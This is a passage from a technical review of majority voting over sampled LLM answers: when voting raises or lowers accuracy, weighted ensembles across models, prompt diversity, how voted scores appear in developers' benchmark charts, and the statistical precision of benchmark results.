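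Voting can still lower accuracy when answers are open-ended. GSM8K and MATH-500 both have open-ended answers, yet voting lost correct answers from the tiny models in Yang and colleagues' study. Scattered errors help only if the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one, and five samples from a weak model may be too few for that.

### Reasoning models and frontier models

In the limit of infinitely many samples, voting lowers accuracy on a question only if the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model's large votes are usually right, voting therefore can't hurt it on most questions. For the six reasoning models in the table, the most common answer is wrong on 27% to 37% of GPQA Diamond questions, so voting can hurt on at most that share. Voting raises each model's average accuracy by 1.2 to 8.0 points. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in the limit is 90.0%, so voting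 can hurt on at most three of the 30 problems.

Bahuguna tried to include three reasoning models, but the budget for hosted models was too small to evaluate them. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, used all 4,096 tokens it was allowed on reasoning every time and never reached an answer. Komiyama and colleagues' results partly fill this gap, but only for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

The one direct report of voting doing worse than a single call to a frontier model is *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026). A vote over three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, against 78.5% for a single call and 80.2% for the best run. The runs often made the same mistake, such as counting an object twice because it appeared in two shots. The best run is an unfair baseline because nobody knows in advance which run it will be, and the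 difference between the vote and a single call could be luck.

Ding measured agreement in a frontier model by drawing ten samples from Claude Opus 4.7 on each of 48 GPQA questions. At least eight samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 36% of those. However, the model's voted accuracy was only 58%, while Qwen3-30B averages 72% with single samples on the full test, so the prompts or the selection of questions probably made Opus look weaker than it is. Ding also notes that some GPQA questions may have wrong gold answers, in which case a correct consensus would be counted as an error.

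For frontier models, Bahuguna cites *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), which tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. The models saw each question in its original form and in three altered versions, such as paraphrases or translations. They answered 8.7% wrong, but 60% of those errors came with highly consistent answers across the versions. In 78% of these consistent errors, every version produced the same wrong answer. Agreement was still informative, since highly consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time and the others 34%.

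Zhang and colleagues reworded the prompt instead of resampling it, and did not compare a vote with a single answer. Their results therefore show errors that voting is unlikely to fix, but not that voting lowers accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, voting uses more computation but is no less accurate than a single sample. Voting can lower accuracy only when some samples are correct but the most common answer is wrong.

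The finance results also complicate the argument about answer format. On FinQA, where models calculate a number from financial tables, 83% of the errors were highly consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the three multiple-choice tests. The comparison is imperfect because not all the alterations apply to open questions. Still, open answers scatter errors only if the model makes different mistakes across samples, and a model that misread the same row of a table each time would repeat the same wrong number.

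## Voting across different models and prompts

Extra samples make a vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, but they can't change which answer that is. Raising the infinite-sample accuracy requires changing the answer distribution, for example by drawing some samples from another model or with another prompt. Komiyama and colleagues choose a model at random before each sample, picking model i with probability w_i, so the distribution of the pooled answers is the average of the models' distributions, weighted by w_i.

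### One sample and many samples

With one sample, the mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of the models' single-sample accuracies, so it is highest when all the weight goes to the most accurate model. On AIME 2025, a mixture of 70% GPT-OSS-20B and 30% Phi-4-reasoning has an expected single-sample accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-OSS-20B alone.

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the most probable answer, and combining samples from different models can change which answer that is. Suppose model A gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and the wrong answer 12 with probability 0.45. Model B also gives the correct answer with probability 0.40, but its most common wrong answer is 77, with probability 0.45. Voting over either model's samples alone gives the wrong answer. In an equal mixture, the correct answer stays at 0.40 while 12 and 77 fall to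 about 0.23 each, so the vote is right. If the correct answer leads in every model's distribution, mixing can't make the vote wrong in the limit, because the correct answer also leads in every weighted average of those distributions.

### Finding the best weights

The gold answer g wins a question in the limit if its weighted probability is higher than that of every wrong answer j:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(p_{i,g}-p_{i,j})>0$$

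Here p_{i,g} and p_{i,j} are the probabilities that model i gives answers g and j. Each inequality is linear in the weights, so the weights for which the vote gets the question right form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

With two models, each polytope is an interval. GPT-OSS-20B wins problem 28 of AIME 2025 and loses problem 30, while Phi-4-reasoning does the reverse. The published tables don't give the shares of the leading wrong answers, so this example assumes that 188 makes up 20 of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 answers to problem 30, and that 625 makes up half of Phi-4-reasoning's answers to problem 28. It also assumes that neither model gives the other's wrong answer. The mixture then wins problem 30 if GPT-OSS-20B's weight is below 0.81 and problem 28 if that weight is above 0.54, so any weight between 0.54 and 0.81 wins both.

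The best weights lie where the most polytopes overlap. The score is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, so a method that improves the weights by following a slope has nothing to follow. Komiyama and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

$$\max_{w,\,y}\ \sum_q y_q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,(p^q_{i,g}-p^q_{i,j})\ \ge\ -m\,(1-y_q)$$

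The constraint applies to every question q and every wrong answer j. y_q is 1 if the program counts the question as won and 0 otherwise. When y_q is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the gold answer must at least tie every wrong answer. When y_q is 0, the large constant m keeps the constraint from having any effect. Such programs can be extremely slow to solve in the worst case, but Komiyama and colleagues report that free solvers can handle about ten models and a thousand questions.

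A range of weights usually gets the same number of questions right in the infinite-sample limit, but a vote over finitely many samples is more accurate when the gold answer leads by a wider margin. The researchers therefore require the gold answer to lead by at least ξ on every question counted as correct, and make ξ as large as possible without reducing the number of correct questions.

The method can give more weight to a less accurate model. On AIME 2024, it gave Datarus-R1-14B a weight of 0.57 and LIMO-v2 0.43, although Datarus is about ten points less accurate with one sample.

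### One more question on AIME 2025

On AIME 2025, the infinite-sample limit of majority voting is 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B and 83.3% for Phi-4-reasoning. Mixing the two with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 raises the limit to 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. The mixture improves on GPT-OSS-20B by one problem, number 30, which Phi-4-reasoning's majority vote gets right. Because GPT-OSS-20B has the larger weight, the mixture also gets problems 13, 22 and 28 right, which Phi-4-reasoning alone would get wrong.

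Majority voting gets problems 14 and 15 wrong with either model. No weighting of the votes could fix problem 15, because neither model ever produced the correct answer. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) points out that reweighting can change which observed answer wins but can't add a new one.

The correct answer has a narrow lead on problem 30, with 20.5% of the mixture at these weights. The wrong answer 188 appeared more often than the correct one in GPT-OSS-20B's log, so it had at least 15 of the 85 samples there, which is at least 12.4% of the mixture. The lead is therefore at most about 8 percentage points, and the vote would need at least about 130 samples to return the correct answer 95% of the time.

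A more basic problem is that Komiyama and colleagues evaluated the weights on the same questions they used to choose them. The best weights cannot score below the best single model on those questions, because giving that model all the weight is one of the options. Some gain is therefore likely even if adding the second model would not help on other questions. The same problem affects their other ensembles, such as a mixture of five models that beat each member on GPQA Diamond with five or more samples.

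They also learned weights from random subsets of the AIME 2025 problems. With five problems, the average limit came close to GPT-OSS-20B's 90.0%. Even this result is somewhat inflated, because they scored the weights on all 30 problems, including the five used to learn them.

### Weights from one year, scores from the next

In a fairer test, Komiyama and colleagues chose the weights using AIME 2024 and scored them on AIME 2025. They tested all 165 three-model combinations of their 11 models. The ensemble matched or beat its strongest member in 106 of them (64.2%), but the paper doesn't report how many of those were ties.

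A much simpler rule is to use only the model with the highest limit on AIME 2024. Based on the published limits, that model matches the strongest of the three on AIME 2025 in at least 119 of the 165 combinations, and in about 141 if ties on AIME 2024 are broken at random. Unlike this rule, an ensemble can beat its strongest member, so the ensembles may still have the higher average score. But for someone who mainly wants to avoid doing worse than the best available model, this rule was safer than optimizing weights.

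### Changing the prompt

A model's answer distribution changes with the prompt, so a vote across prompts also converges on the answer with the highest average probability. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* varied the prompts for GPT-4o-mini by inserting solution ideas from a pool of four models. With 100 samples per question, coverage rose from 73% to 79% on MATH and from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro. However, varying the prompts did not consistently improve majority-vote accuracy on MATH.

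In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) tested varied prompts under the conditions of AIMO 3, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition, where entrants had five hours on one GPU. The report covers more than 23 experiments with three models on the competition's 50 olympiad-level problems. The main system made eight attempts per problem with GPT-OSS-120B, let it run Python code, and gave confident attempts somewhat more weight in the vote. Besides the original step-by-step prompt, Nitarach wrote prompts that told the model to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it.

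| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Eight original | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five original, one of each other prompt | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Eight small cases | 37 |
| Eight backwards | 39 |
| Eight classify | 36 |

The data don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity steadily lowers the score. The 21 baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, and each mixture ran only once, so all three results are compatible with no effect. A single run can be misleading, as when another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41, then 38 and 34 when repeated. The experiments do make a large benefit from these prompts unlikely.

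The report's explanation is even weaker. Nitarach argues that sampling at a high temperature already makes errors independent, citing negative correlations between attempts on all 19 problems where the formula applied. But these correlations contain no information about the model, because the formula estimates the success rate from the same votes whose correlation it measures. For any mix of right and wrong answers across N attempts, it simplifies to −1/(N − 1), which is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three.

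Changing the model had a much larger effect. GPT-OSS-20B solved an average of 31.0 problems with the same eight attempts, about eight fewer than GPT-OSS-120B. Its score fell to 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt got less time and single-attempt accuracy dropped from 61% to 52%. The result supports choosing a strong model, but it isn't evidence against weighted ensembles because Nitarach never mixed models within one vote.

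Prompt variation can still make attempts less alike. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured how strongly attempts tend to succeed on the same questions. Varied prompt templates lowered this correlation in 55 of 60 model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 16%. Lower correlation doesn't guarantee a better vote. If a model has a 40% chance of success on every two-answer question, the correlation is zero, but the vote is always wrong in the infinite-sample limit.

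Diversity can help more when the answer is selected by a method other than voting. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes olympiad proofs and uses models to judge them. Doubling the number of first-round attempts by one version of the model from 128 to 256 produced only one more accepted problem. An ensemble of several versions beat every system that used only one, although it also used more computation.

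### Questions that every model misses

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 1 − β on the accuracy of any system that returns one of its members' answers, where β is the share of questions that all the members get wrong. This is the oracle bound with models in place of samples. On two of 30 AIME problems, the most common answers from GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning are both wrong, so choosing between those answers can score at most 93.3%. Their mixture reaches that score. A vote over the full answer distributions could in principle score higher, as it did for models A and B in the invented example.

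The pairwise correlation between models' errors, the usual measure of how similarly they fail, doesn't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of the first two are independent. If the third is wrong when exactly one of the first two is wrong, and right otherwise, the three are never all wrong together. If it is instead wrong when the first two are both right or both wrong, and right otherwise, all three fail on a quarter of the questions. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases.

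In June 2026, the paper reported that all 67 models in its pool failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions, a β of 5.2%. The project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew that finding in September. Sixteen of the failures were grading errors, such as a reference answer of "x=5" that no response could match, and one was a truncated answer. The corrected β is zero, so perfect selection among all 67 models would score 100%, only 1.2 points above the best single model's 98.8%.

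After the audit, the site lists no question from its AIME, GPQA or competition programming sets that every model gets wrong. On multiple-choice tests this is weak evidence of ability, because lucky guesses count. The bound is correct, but with a large pool of models it is usually too high to be useful. It is harder to know which model to trust on each question.

### When a second model helps

Weaker models can lower accuracy by outvoting a stronger one. Suppose three models answer two-option questions independently, one with 90% accuracy and the others with 70%. A simple majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. If the best model's accuracy is 80%, the majority scores 82.6% and the weaker models help. Weighting each vote by the logarithm of the model's odds of being right avoids this problem, and is the best possible rule when errors are independent. In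 the first example, the best model's weight exceeds the other two combined, so it always decides the answer. When errors are correlated, the most accurate models don't always make the best ensemble, because a near-copy of the best model adds almost nothing.

The June version of *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found the same pattern in real models. Across 455 combinations of three models, an unweighted vote on hard questions scored 10 points below the best member on average. But among six models of similar accuracy, combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. These figures predate the grading correction.

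Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, derives an exact account of the gain from adding a weaker model to a stronger one. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, d the share that only the stronger one gets right, and z the share that both get wrong. Apart from ties, the change in accuracy is

$$L=\alpha r-\gamma d+\beta z$$

where α is the fraction of r that the combined vote gets right, γ is the fraction of d that it spoils, and β is now the fraction of z that it repairs. Since d equals r plus the accuracy gap between the models, a wider gap leaves more to spoil. For GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2025, r is one question and d is three. Leaving aside repairs, the vote must rescue questions at more than three times the rate it spoils them. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it rescues the one and spoils none.

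Ali tested this account with ten open-weight models on two science benchmarks and a set of digital forensics tasks. The ordinary correlation between two models' successes explained at most 9% of the variation in gains. A version adjusted for the models' accuracies explained 67% on SuperGPQA. This version compares the number of questions the weaker model solves when the stronger one fails with the number expected if the models failed independently. If their failures were independent, Phi-4-reasoning would be expected to solve 2.5 of GPT-OSS-20B's three lost AIME problems, but it solves one.

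Ali also combined this measure with the accuracy gap and the pair's average accuracy to predict gains before pooling any answers. With settings fixed on SuperGPQA, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual gains on the forensics tasks, but only 0.51 on GPQA Diamond. The predictions are good enough to rule out poor pairs, but a promising pair still needs to be tested on new questions with known answers.

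## What voted scores say about benchmarks

Reporting a majority vote instead of a single sample changes the published score but not the answer distribution, whereas adding a second model changes the distribution itself. Developers have reported both single-sample and voted scores since the first reasoning models.

### Votes in developers' charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and its bar charts gave two scores per test. The solid part of each bar showed single-sample accuracy, and the shaded part showed the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples. The table gives the percentages from the appendix, with the single-sample score first.

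| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3, 13.4 | 44.6, 56.7 | 74.4, 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6, 56.1 | 73.3, 78.3 | 77.3, 78.0 |
| Biology questions only | 61.6, 63.2 | 65.9, 73.7 | 69.2, 68.4 |
| Chemistry questions only | 40.2, 43.0 | 59.9, 60.2 | 64.7, 65.6 |
| Physics questions only | 59.5, 68.6 | 89.4, 89.5 | 92.8, 94.2 |

Voting removed 35% of o1's errors on AIME 2024 but only 3% of its errors on GPQA Diamond. Later open-weight models show a similar contrast between the two tests.

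The table probably has a mistake in its voted GPQA Diamond scores, which also put o1-preview slightly ahead of o1. The subject scores fit 19 biology, 93 chemistry and 86 physics questions, which add up to the test's 198. With those counts, the voted subject scores come to 147 correct answers for o1-preview, or 74.2%, and 155 for o1, or 78.3%. The 78.3% in the o1-preview column may be o1's score.

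OpenAI also claimed that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the US on the AIME. That claim is based on a score of 93%, not on either score in the table. o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 samples per problem. The same announcement reports 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem and 362 points with 10,000, which is above the gold medal threshold.

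The best-known dispute over voted scores began in February 2025 with xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), which introduced a reasoning model a week after that year's AIME. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, xAI's highest AIME 2025 scores, 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for Grok 3 mini, came from majority votes over 64 samples per problem. Critics objected that xAI's chart compared these scores with those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high but showed no voted score for that model. With one sample per problem, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high, according to an article reposted on the Kowatek blog. Igor Babushkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Those charts, however, compared only OpenAI's own models.

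The critics had the better argument, because comparing one model's voted score with another's single-sample score can easily reverse their ranking. For the 11 models in the log that Komiyama and colleagues released, voting over unlimited samples adds between 4 and 23 points on AIME 2025. Voted scores are legitimate results, but a fair chart has to show them for every model or for none.

### Contest scores in 2026

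The AIME no longer separates the strongest models. LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* lists 35 models with scores from 29.3% to 99.2%. The top entry doesn't include who ran the test or with what software, so readers have to guess how many samples are behind the score. It may be an average over four runs of the 30 problems, since one miss in 120 attempts gives 99.2% and no single run can.

Vals AI has stopped testing new models on its *AIME* benchmark because scores are too close to the maximum. On April 16, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the benchmark's table with 98.13%, followed by GPT 5.2 and Muse Spark with 96.88% each.

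Developers still report scores differently. The Hermes 4 report, for example, averages single-sample accuracy over 64 runs, while the AliceAI report gives coverage with 32 samples. Only the averaged accuracy can be compared with an ordinary single-sample score.

Harder contests often ask for proofs, which a majority vote can't tally because there are no final answers to compare. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, therefore has a program check final answers and judges mark written proofs criterion by criterion, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page. The collection has 1,734 items, with results for each. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists only one score, which isn't enough to show what the best models score. MiniMax M3's developer reported that score, 36 points out of 42. Two judge models graded each proof, and the lower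 mark counted.

An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Math competitions*, reported that models from the GPT-5 period scored above 95% on contest problems rated 5 or lower for difficulty. GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7, and Epoch AI attributed the remaining errors to a lack of reliability. Voting can help with such errors if the correct answer is already the most common one.

AI has since moved well beyond contest problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Majority voting is unnecessary when Lean can check a proof.

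### Four scores from the same samples

Kelly and colleagues add a stricter score to the usual ones. If a model gives c correct answers in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, drawn without replacement, are all correct is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Coverage rises with k, whereas pass^k falls. The AIME 2025 counts for GPT-OSS-20B show how far apart the scores can be.

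| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Four samples out of four are correct | 52% |
| One sample is correct | 74% |
| The most common answer is correct | 90% |
| At least one sample out of four is correct | 90% |

The last two scores agree by coincidence. In the infinite-sample limit, majority voting gives full credit for problem 13, where one sample in five is correct, and no credit for problem 30. Coverage with four samples gives partial credit for both.

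The most useful score depends on how the model will be used. Someone who will ask the model once needs the single-sample score. The majority-vote limit is relevant to someone who can draw many samples and whose questions have short answers. Coverage is relevant to someone with a reliable checker. Someone who automates a task and runs it repeatedly, with nobody checking the results, needs something closer to pass^k.

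*Humanity's First Exam* measures this last kind of reliability on easy tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt from each of 18 models. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a much wider spread than in their single-attempt scores.

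If every prompt had a 97% success rate, 16 correct answers in a row would occur only 61% of the time. The measured average is far higher, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of families. The benchmark doesn't report votes, and its scores aren't enough to tell how many of the failures voting would correct. With enough samples, voting would give the right answer on a prompt that a model answers correctly five times in six, but not on one that it always gets wrong.

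The same five models also scored 100% on a family version of coverage, but this is a very lenient test. A family counts as solved if any of the 16 answers is correct, so a model can pass by solving the original prompt even if it fails all three variants.

### How the limit reorders models

Two models with the same single-sample accuracy can have different majority-voting limits. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B both score 74.4% with one sample, but their limits are 90.0% and 80.0%. Phi-4-reasoning scores ten points lower than Qwen3-14B with one sample, but its limit is 3.3 points higher, a difference of one problem.

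The 11 models in the log form 55 pairs. On AIME 2025, 45 pairs have the same order by one-sample score as by voted score in the infinite-sample limit, and six pairs reverse. Three more pairs tie in the limit, and GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B tie with one sample. On AIME 2024, seven pairs reverse and 12 tie in the limit.

The agreement between the single-sample and limit rankings, measured by Kendall's τ with the usual adjustment for ties, is 0.74 on AIME 2025 and 0.60 on AIME 2024. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so it ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

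For comparison, Hariri and colleagues measured how much sampling luck alone changes a ranking. They ranked their 20 models by average accuracy over all 80 attempts per question, then kept one attempt per question and tried to recover that ranking. The best methods reached an average τ of 0.78 on AIME 2024, 0.80 on AIME 2025 and 0.86 on the easiest contest, BrUMO 2025. With 20 models, a τ of 0.80 means about 19 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order.

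Switching from single-sample accuracy to the limit therefore changes the AIME rankings at least as much as keeping only one run out of 80. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of models and many models tie in the limit.

More problems made single-run rankings more reliable. When Hariri and colleagues pooled the four contests, the best methods reached 0.865 with one attempt per question. They also found that using one greedy answer per question as prior information reduced the variance of single-run rankings by 16% to 52%, but could bias them where greedy and sampled answers disagreed. It did not help on HMMT 2025, the hardest of the four contests.

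The choice of ranking method mattered much less once all 80 attempts were available. Across 72 methods, average agreement with the reference ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95 on each contest. Some of these methods rank models by election rules, but none ranks them by the accuracy of a majority vote over answers.

### Settings that belong to the score

A limit score describes a model together with its prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and answer extraction program. Changing any of these can change which answer is most common, and more samples won't undo the change.

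Reasoning effort alone can affect a voted score as much as the choice of model. Gui and colleagues calculated that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on SuperGPQA with nine-sample votes was 39.1% at low effort, 45.5% at medium and 47.7% at high.

Answer extraction can matter even more. Gui and colleagues reported a voted accuracy of 54.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 when a mathematical checker read each output. For the same outputs, voted accuracy fell to 37.4% when the program accepted only the last boxed expression, because 36.5% of the outputs then had no usable answer.

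Komiyama and colleagues say they did not set out to show that some models are better than others. They used one prompt for nearly all the models and limited the length of each attempt. On the AIME, the limit was 100,000 tokens or the model's maximum, whichever was smaller, with 2,500 tokens set aside for the prompt. EXAONE-Deep-32B can handle only about 32,000 tokens, so it had far less room for each attempt than some of the others.

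Models also differ in how many tokens they use per sample. The token totals in the published log work out to about 3,600 tokens per answer for GPT-OSS-20B and 14,900 for Qwen3-14B. These averages cover different mixtures of questions, but the gap is large. At those rates, five samples from GPT-OSS-20B use about 18,000 tokens, not much more than one from Qwen3-14B. The two models tie on AIME 2025 with one sample each, but voting over five samples raises GPT-OSS-20B's score to 85.4%.

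McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend publishing scores as a curve against computation for this reason. At the UK AI Security Institute, they tested three generations of Claude Opus and GPT-5 models on five benchmarks and added results from two cybersecurity tests. The main experiment capped each attempt at between 5 and 30 million tokens and let the model submit up to 999 answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the cap was 5 million tokens, compared with a typical published budget of 64,000.

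Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress between generations. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so each one is worth more than eight percentage points.

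These curves measure something different from a vote. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct and stopped at the first success, a form of oracle stopping. In the other, the model had to decide without this feedback whether to revise its answer. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. A curve's label should therefore include the selection rule as well as the amount of computation.

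### How precise the scores are

If a model's success rate on question i is p_i, one run of a Q-question exam has a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{Q}p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Given GPT-OSS-20B's success rates on AIME 2025, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Averaging over R runs divides that standard deviation by √R.

Generalizing to other problems adds another source of error, because 30 new problems could be easier or harder for the model. GPT-OSS-20B's success rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points across the 30 problems. Dividing by √30 gives a standard error of 5.5 points, which more runs on the same problems can't reduce. The next table combines both sources of error, treating the 30 problems as a random sample from a larger pool.

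| Runs of AIME 2025 | Standard error for these 30 problems | Standard error for similar new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 4 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.5 |

Bay and Yearick reach a striking conclusion from the same arithmetic. They treat the samples of one problem like members of one household in a survey, whose answers tend to be alike. If ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two samples of the same problem, n samples per problem are worth only

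$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and the value approaches 1/ρ as n grows. In Brown and colleagues' logs, ρ is between 0.41 and 0.61, so Bay and Yearick conclude that 10,000 samples per problem are worth about two for estimating benchmark accuracy.

GPT-OSS-20B's counts on AIME 2025 give almost the same result. The correlation is about 0.46, which puts the ceiling at 2.2 samples. The right-hand column of the table gives a similar ceiling, since (8.0/5.5)² is about 2.1.

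But the conclusion holds only for that column. The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems, which cause no uncertainty when the exam is fixed. For the same 30 problems, 64 runs count as 64 independent runs and reduce the standard error by a factor of eight. Bay and Yearick explain that the ceiling comes from the spread between problems, but their summary that extra samples soon add nothing is too sweeping.

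A developer comparing two versions of a model on AIME 2025 can therefore learn a good deal from 64 runs. Someone who wants to estimate how well a model does on competition mathematics in general needs more problems. If similar problems were available, one sample on each of 1,920 problems would have a standard error of about 1 point, compared with 5.5 points for 64 samples on each of 30. Following the advice to stop at about two samples per problem still loses some precision on a short exam. With ρ at 0.46, two samples are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and eight are equivalent to 1.9.

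### Comparing two models on one exam

Comparisons between models are more precise than the individual scores suggest, because problems that are hard for one model are often hard for another. GPT-OSS-20B's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2025 is 10.2 points higher than Phi-4-reasoning's. Treating the two scores as independent would give this difference a standard error of about 8 points on similar new problems. Calculating the difference problem by problem reduces the standard error to 3.2 points, less than a third of the lead.

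The infinite-sample limit separates these two models much less clearly. It reduces each model's result on a question to right or wrong, and the two models differ on only four questions. GPT-OSS-20B gets three of them right and Phi-4-reasoning gets the other. GPT-OSS-20B therefore leads by 6.7 points, with a standard error of 6.7 points.

A 30-question exam can establish little about models' limits, as a sign test shows. The test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If two models' votes differ on six questions and all six favor the same model, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁶, or 3.1%. With five questions it is 6.3%. Claiming at the conventional 5% level that one model has a higher limit on similar problems therefore requires a lead of at least six questions, or 20 points, on one AIME year. GPT-OSS-20B leads Qwen3-14B by three questions,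 so the p-value for that lead can't be below 25%.

Single-sample accuracy, averaged over many runs, is therefore the better starting point for ranking models. The majority-vote limit is more useful for explaining a model's errors, because the gap between it and single-sample accuracy shows how much accuracy voting could recover.

### Estimating a vote from an incomplete log

Many published logs record only whether each answer was right or wrong, which isn't enough to calculate voted accuracy. The range of possible scores is even wider if the log doesn't record how many outputs had no readable answer, because every wrong output might then have cast no vote, in which case a single correct sample would win.

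Gui and colleagues measured these ranges for majority votes over nine samples, using 80 stored outputs for each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions. The outputs came from GPT-OSS-20B at three effort settings and from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When only right and wrong marks were known, the possible scores spanned 16 to 33 points, depending on the model and setting. Also recording the number of unreadable outputs reduced the range to between 11 and 21 points. Adding the number of answer options, which limits how many different wrong answers are possible, reduced it to between 8 and 14.

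Knowing the number of possible answers wouldn't help on the AIME. Each problem has 999 possible wrong answers, so the wrong answers in 80 samples could all be different.

Incomplete logs are even less useful for deciding how many samples to vote over. Gui and colleagues calculated the range of possible gains from increasing the vote from nine samples to 17. Subtracting one vote's range of possible scores from the other's exaggerates the uncertainty, because it allows the wrong answers to agree in one vote and differ in the other. Requiring the same set of wrong answers in both votes narrowed the range of gains by about 78% on SuperGPQA. The range still included zero for all four sets of outputs, so right and wrong marks alone weren't enough to tell whether the larger vote was better on average.

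A count of each answer solves the problem. Gui and colleagues wrote a program that uses these counts to calculate the exact average over every possible batch of a given size, without listing the batches. In 14 of 15 tests, it was faster than simulating 2,000 random batches. Developers who publish voted scores could easily release the counts, which take little space. They would also need to describe their answer extraction program, because the result would still depend on it.

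### Saturation and wrong gold answers

Voting brings the scores of different models closer together. On MATH-500, the seven models tested by Komiyama and colleagues have single-sample accuracies from 87.8% to 95.4%, a difference of 38 problems. Their infinite-sample limits range from 94.4% to 96.2%, a difference of nine problems. On AIME 2024, five models have the same limit, 86.7%, although their single-sample accuracies range from 71.5% to 83.0%.

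Majority-vote limits stop distinguishing models on a benchmark before single-sample accuracy does. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question has a limit of 100%, and so does one that is right 99% of the time. The second is much more reliable, but only scores based on single samples or repeated success can show the difference.

Memorized answers can have a similar effect. AIME problems and solutions become public soon after the exam, so later models may have seen them in training. With infinitely many samples, a model gets full credit for a question if the memorized answer is even slightly more common than any other.

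Wrong gold answers also limit voted scores. If 2% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong, a model whose most common answer is always correct scores 98% in the infinite-sample limit. A model can score higher only if its most common answer matches some of the wrong gold answers.

Voting also increases the penalty for a wrong gold answer. Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question 60% of the time and the benchmark's wrong answer 30% of the time. Its expected score on that question is 0.30 with one sample and zero in the infinite-sample limit. A weaker model that usually gives the benchmark's wrong answer gets full credit in the limit.

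These faults matter most when scores are high. Suppose 2% of the gold answers are wrong and a model never agrees with them. If the model's most common answer is also wrong on 20% of the other questions, faulty gold answers account for about 9% of the questions it is marked wrong on. If its most common answer is wrong on only 2% of the other questions, faulty gold answers account for about half.

MATH-500 may already be close to that point. The audit described in the previous section covered 330 of its questions and traced apparent failures on 16 of them (4.8%) to grading errors. The best limits in the log that Komiyama and colleagues released fall about 4% short of a perfect score. They used a different grading program, so the same errors may not apply, but they warn that their answer extraction is imperfect on this test in particular.

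Benchmarks built from questions that models fail are especially vulnerable to wrong gold answers, because a question with one looks like a difficult question. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong at least once. They then had people solve the original prompts, and 251 prompt families passed that check. A further audit removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguous wording, unfaithful variants and wrong gold answers.

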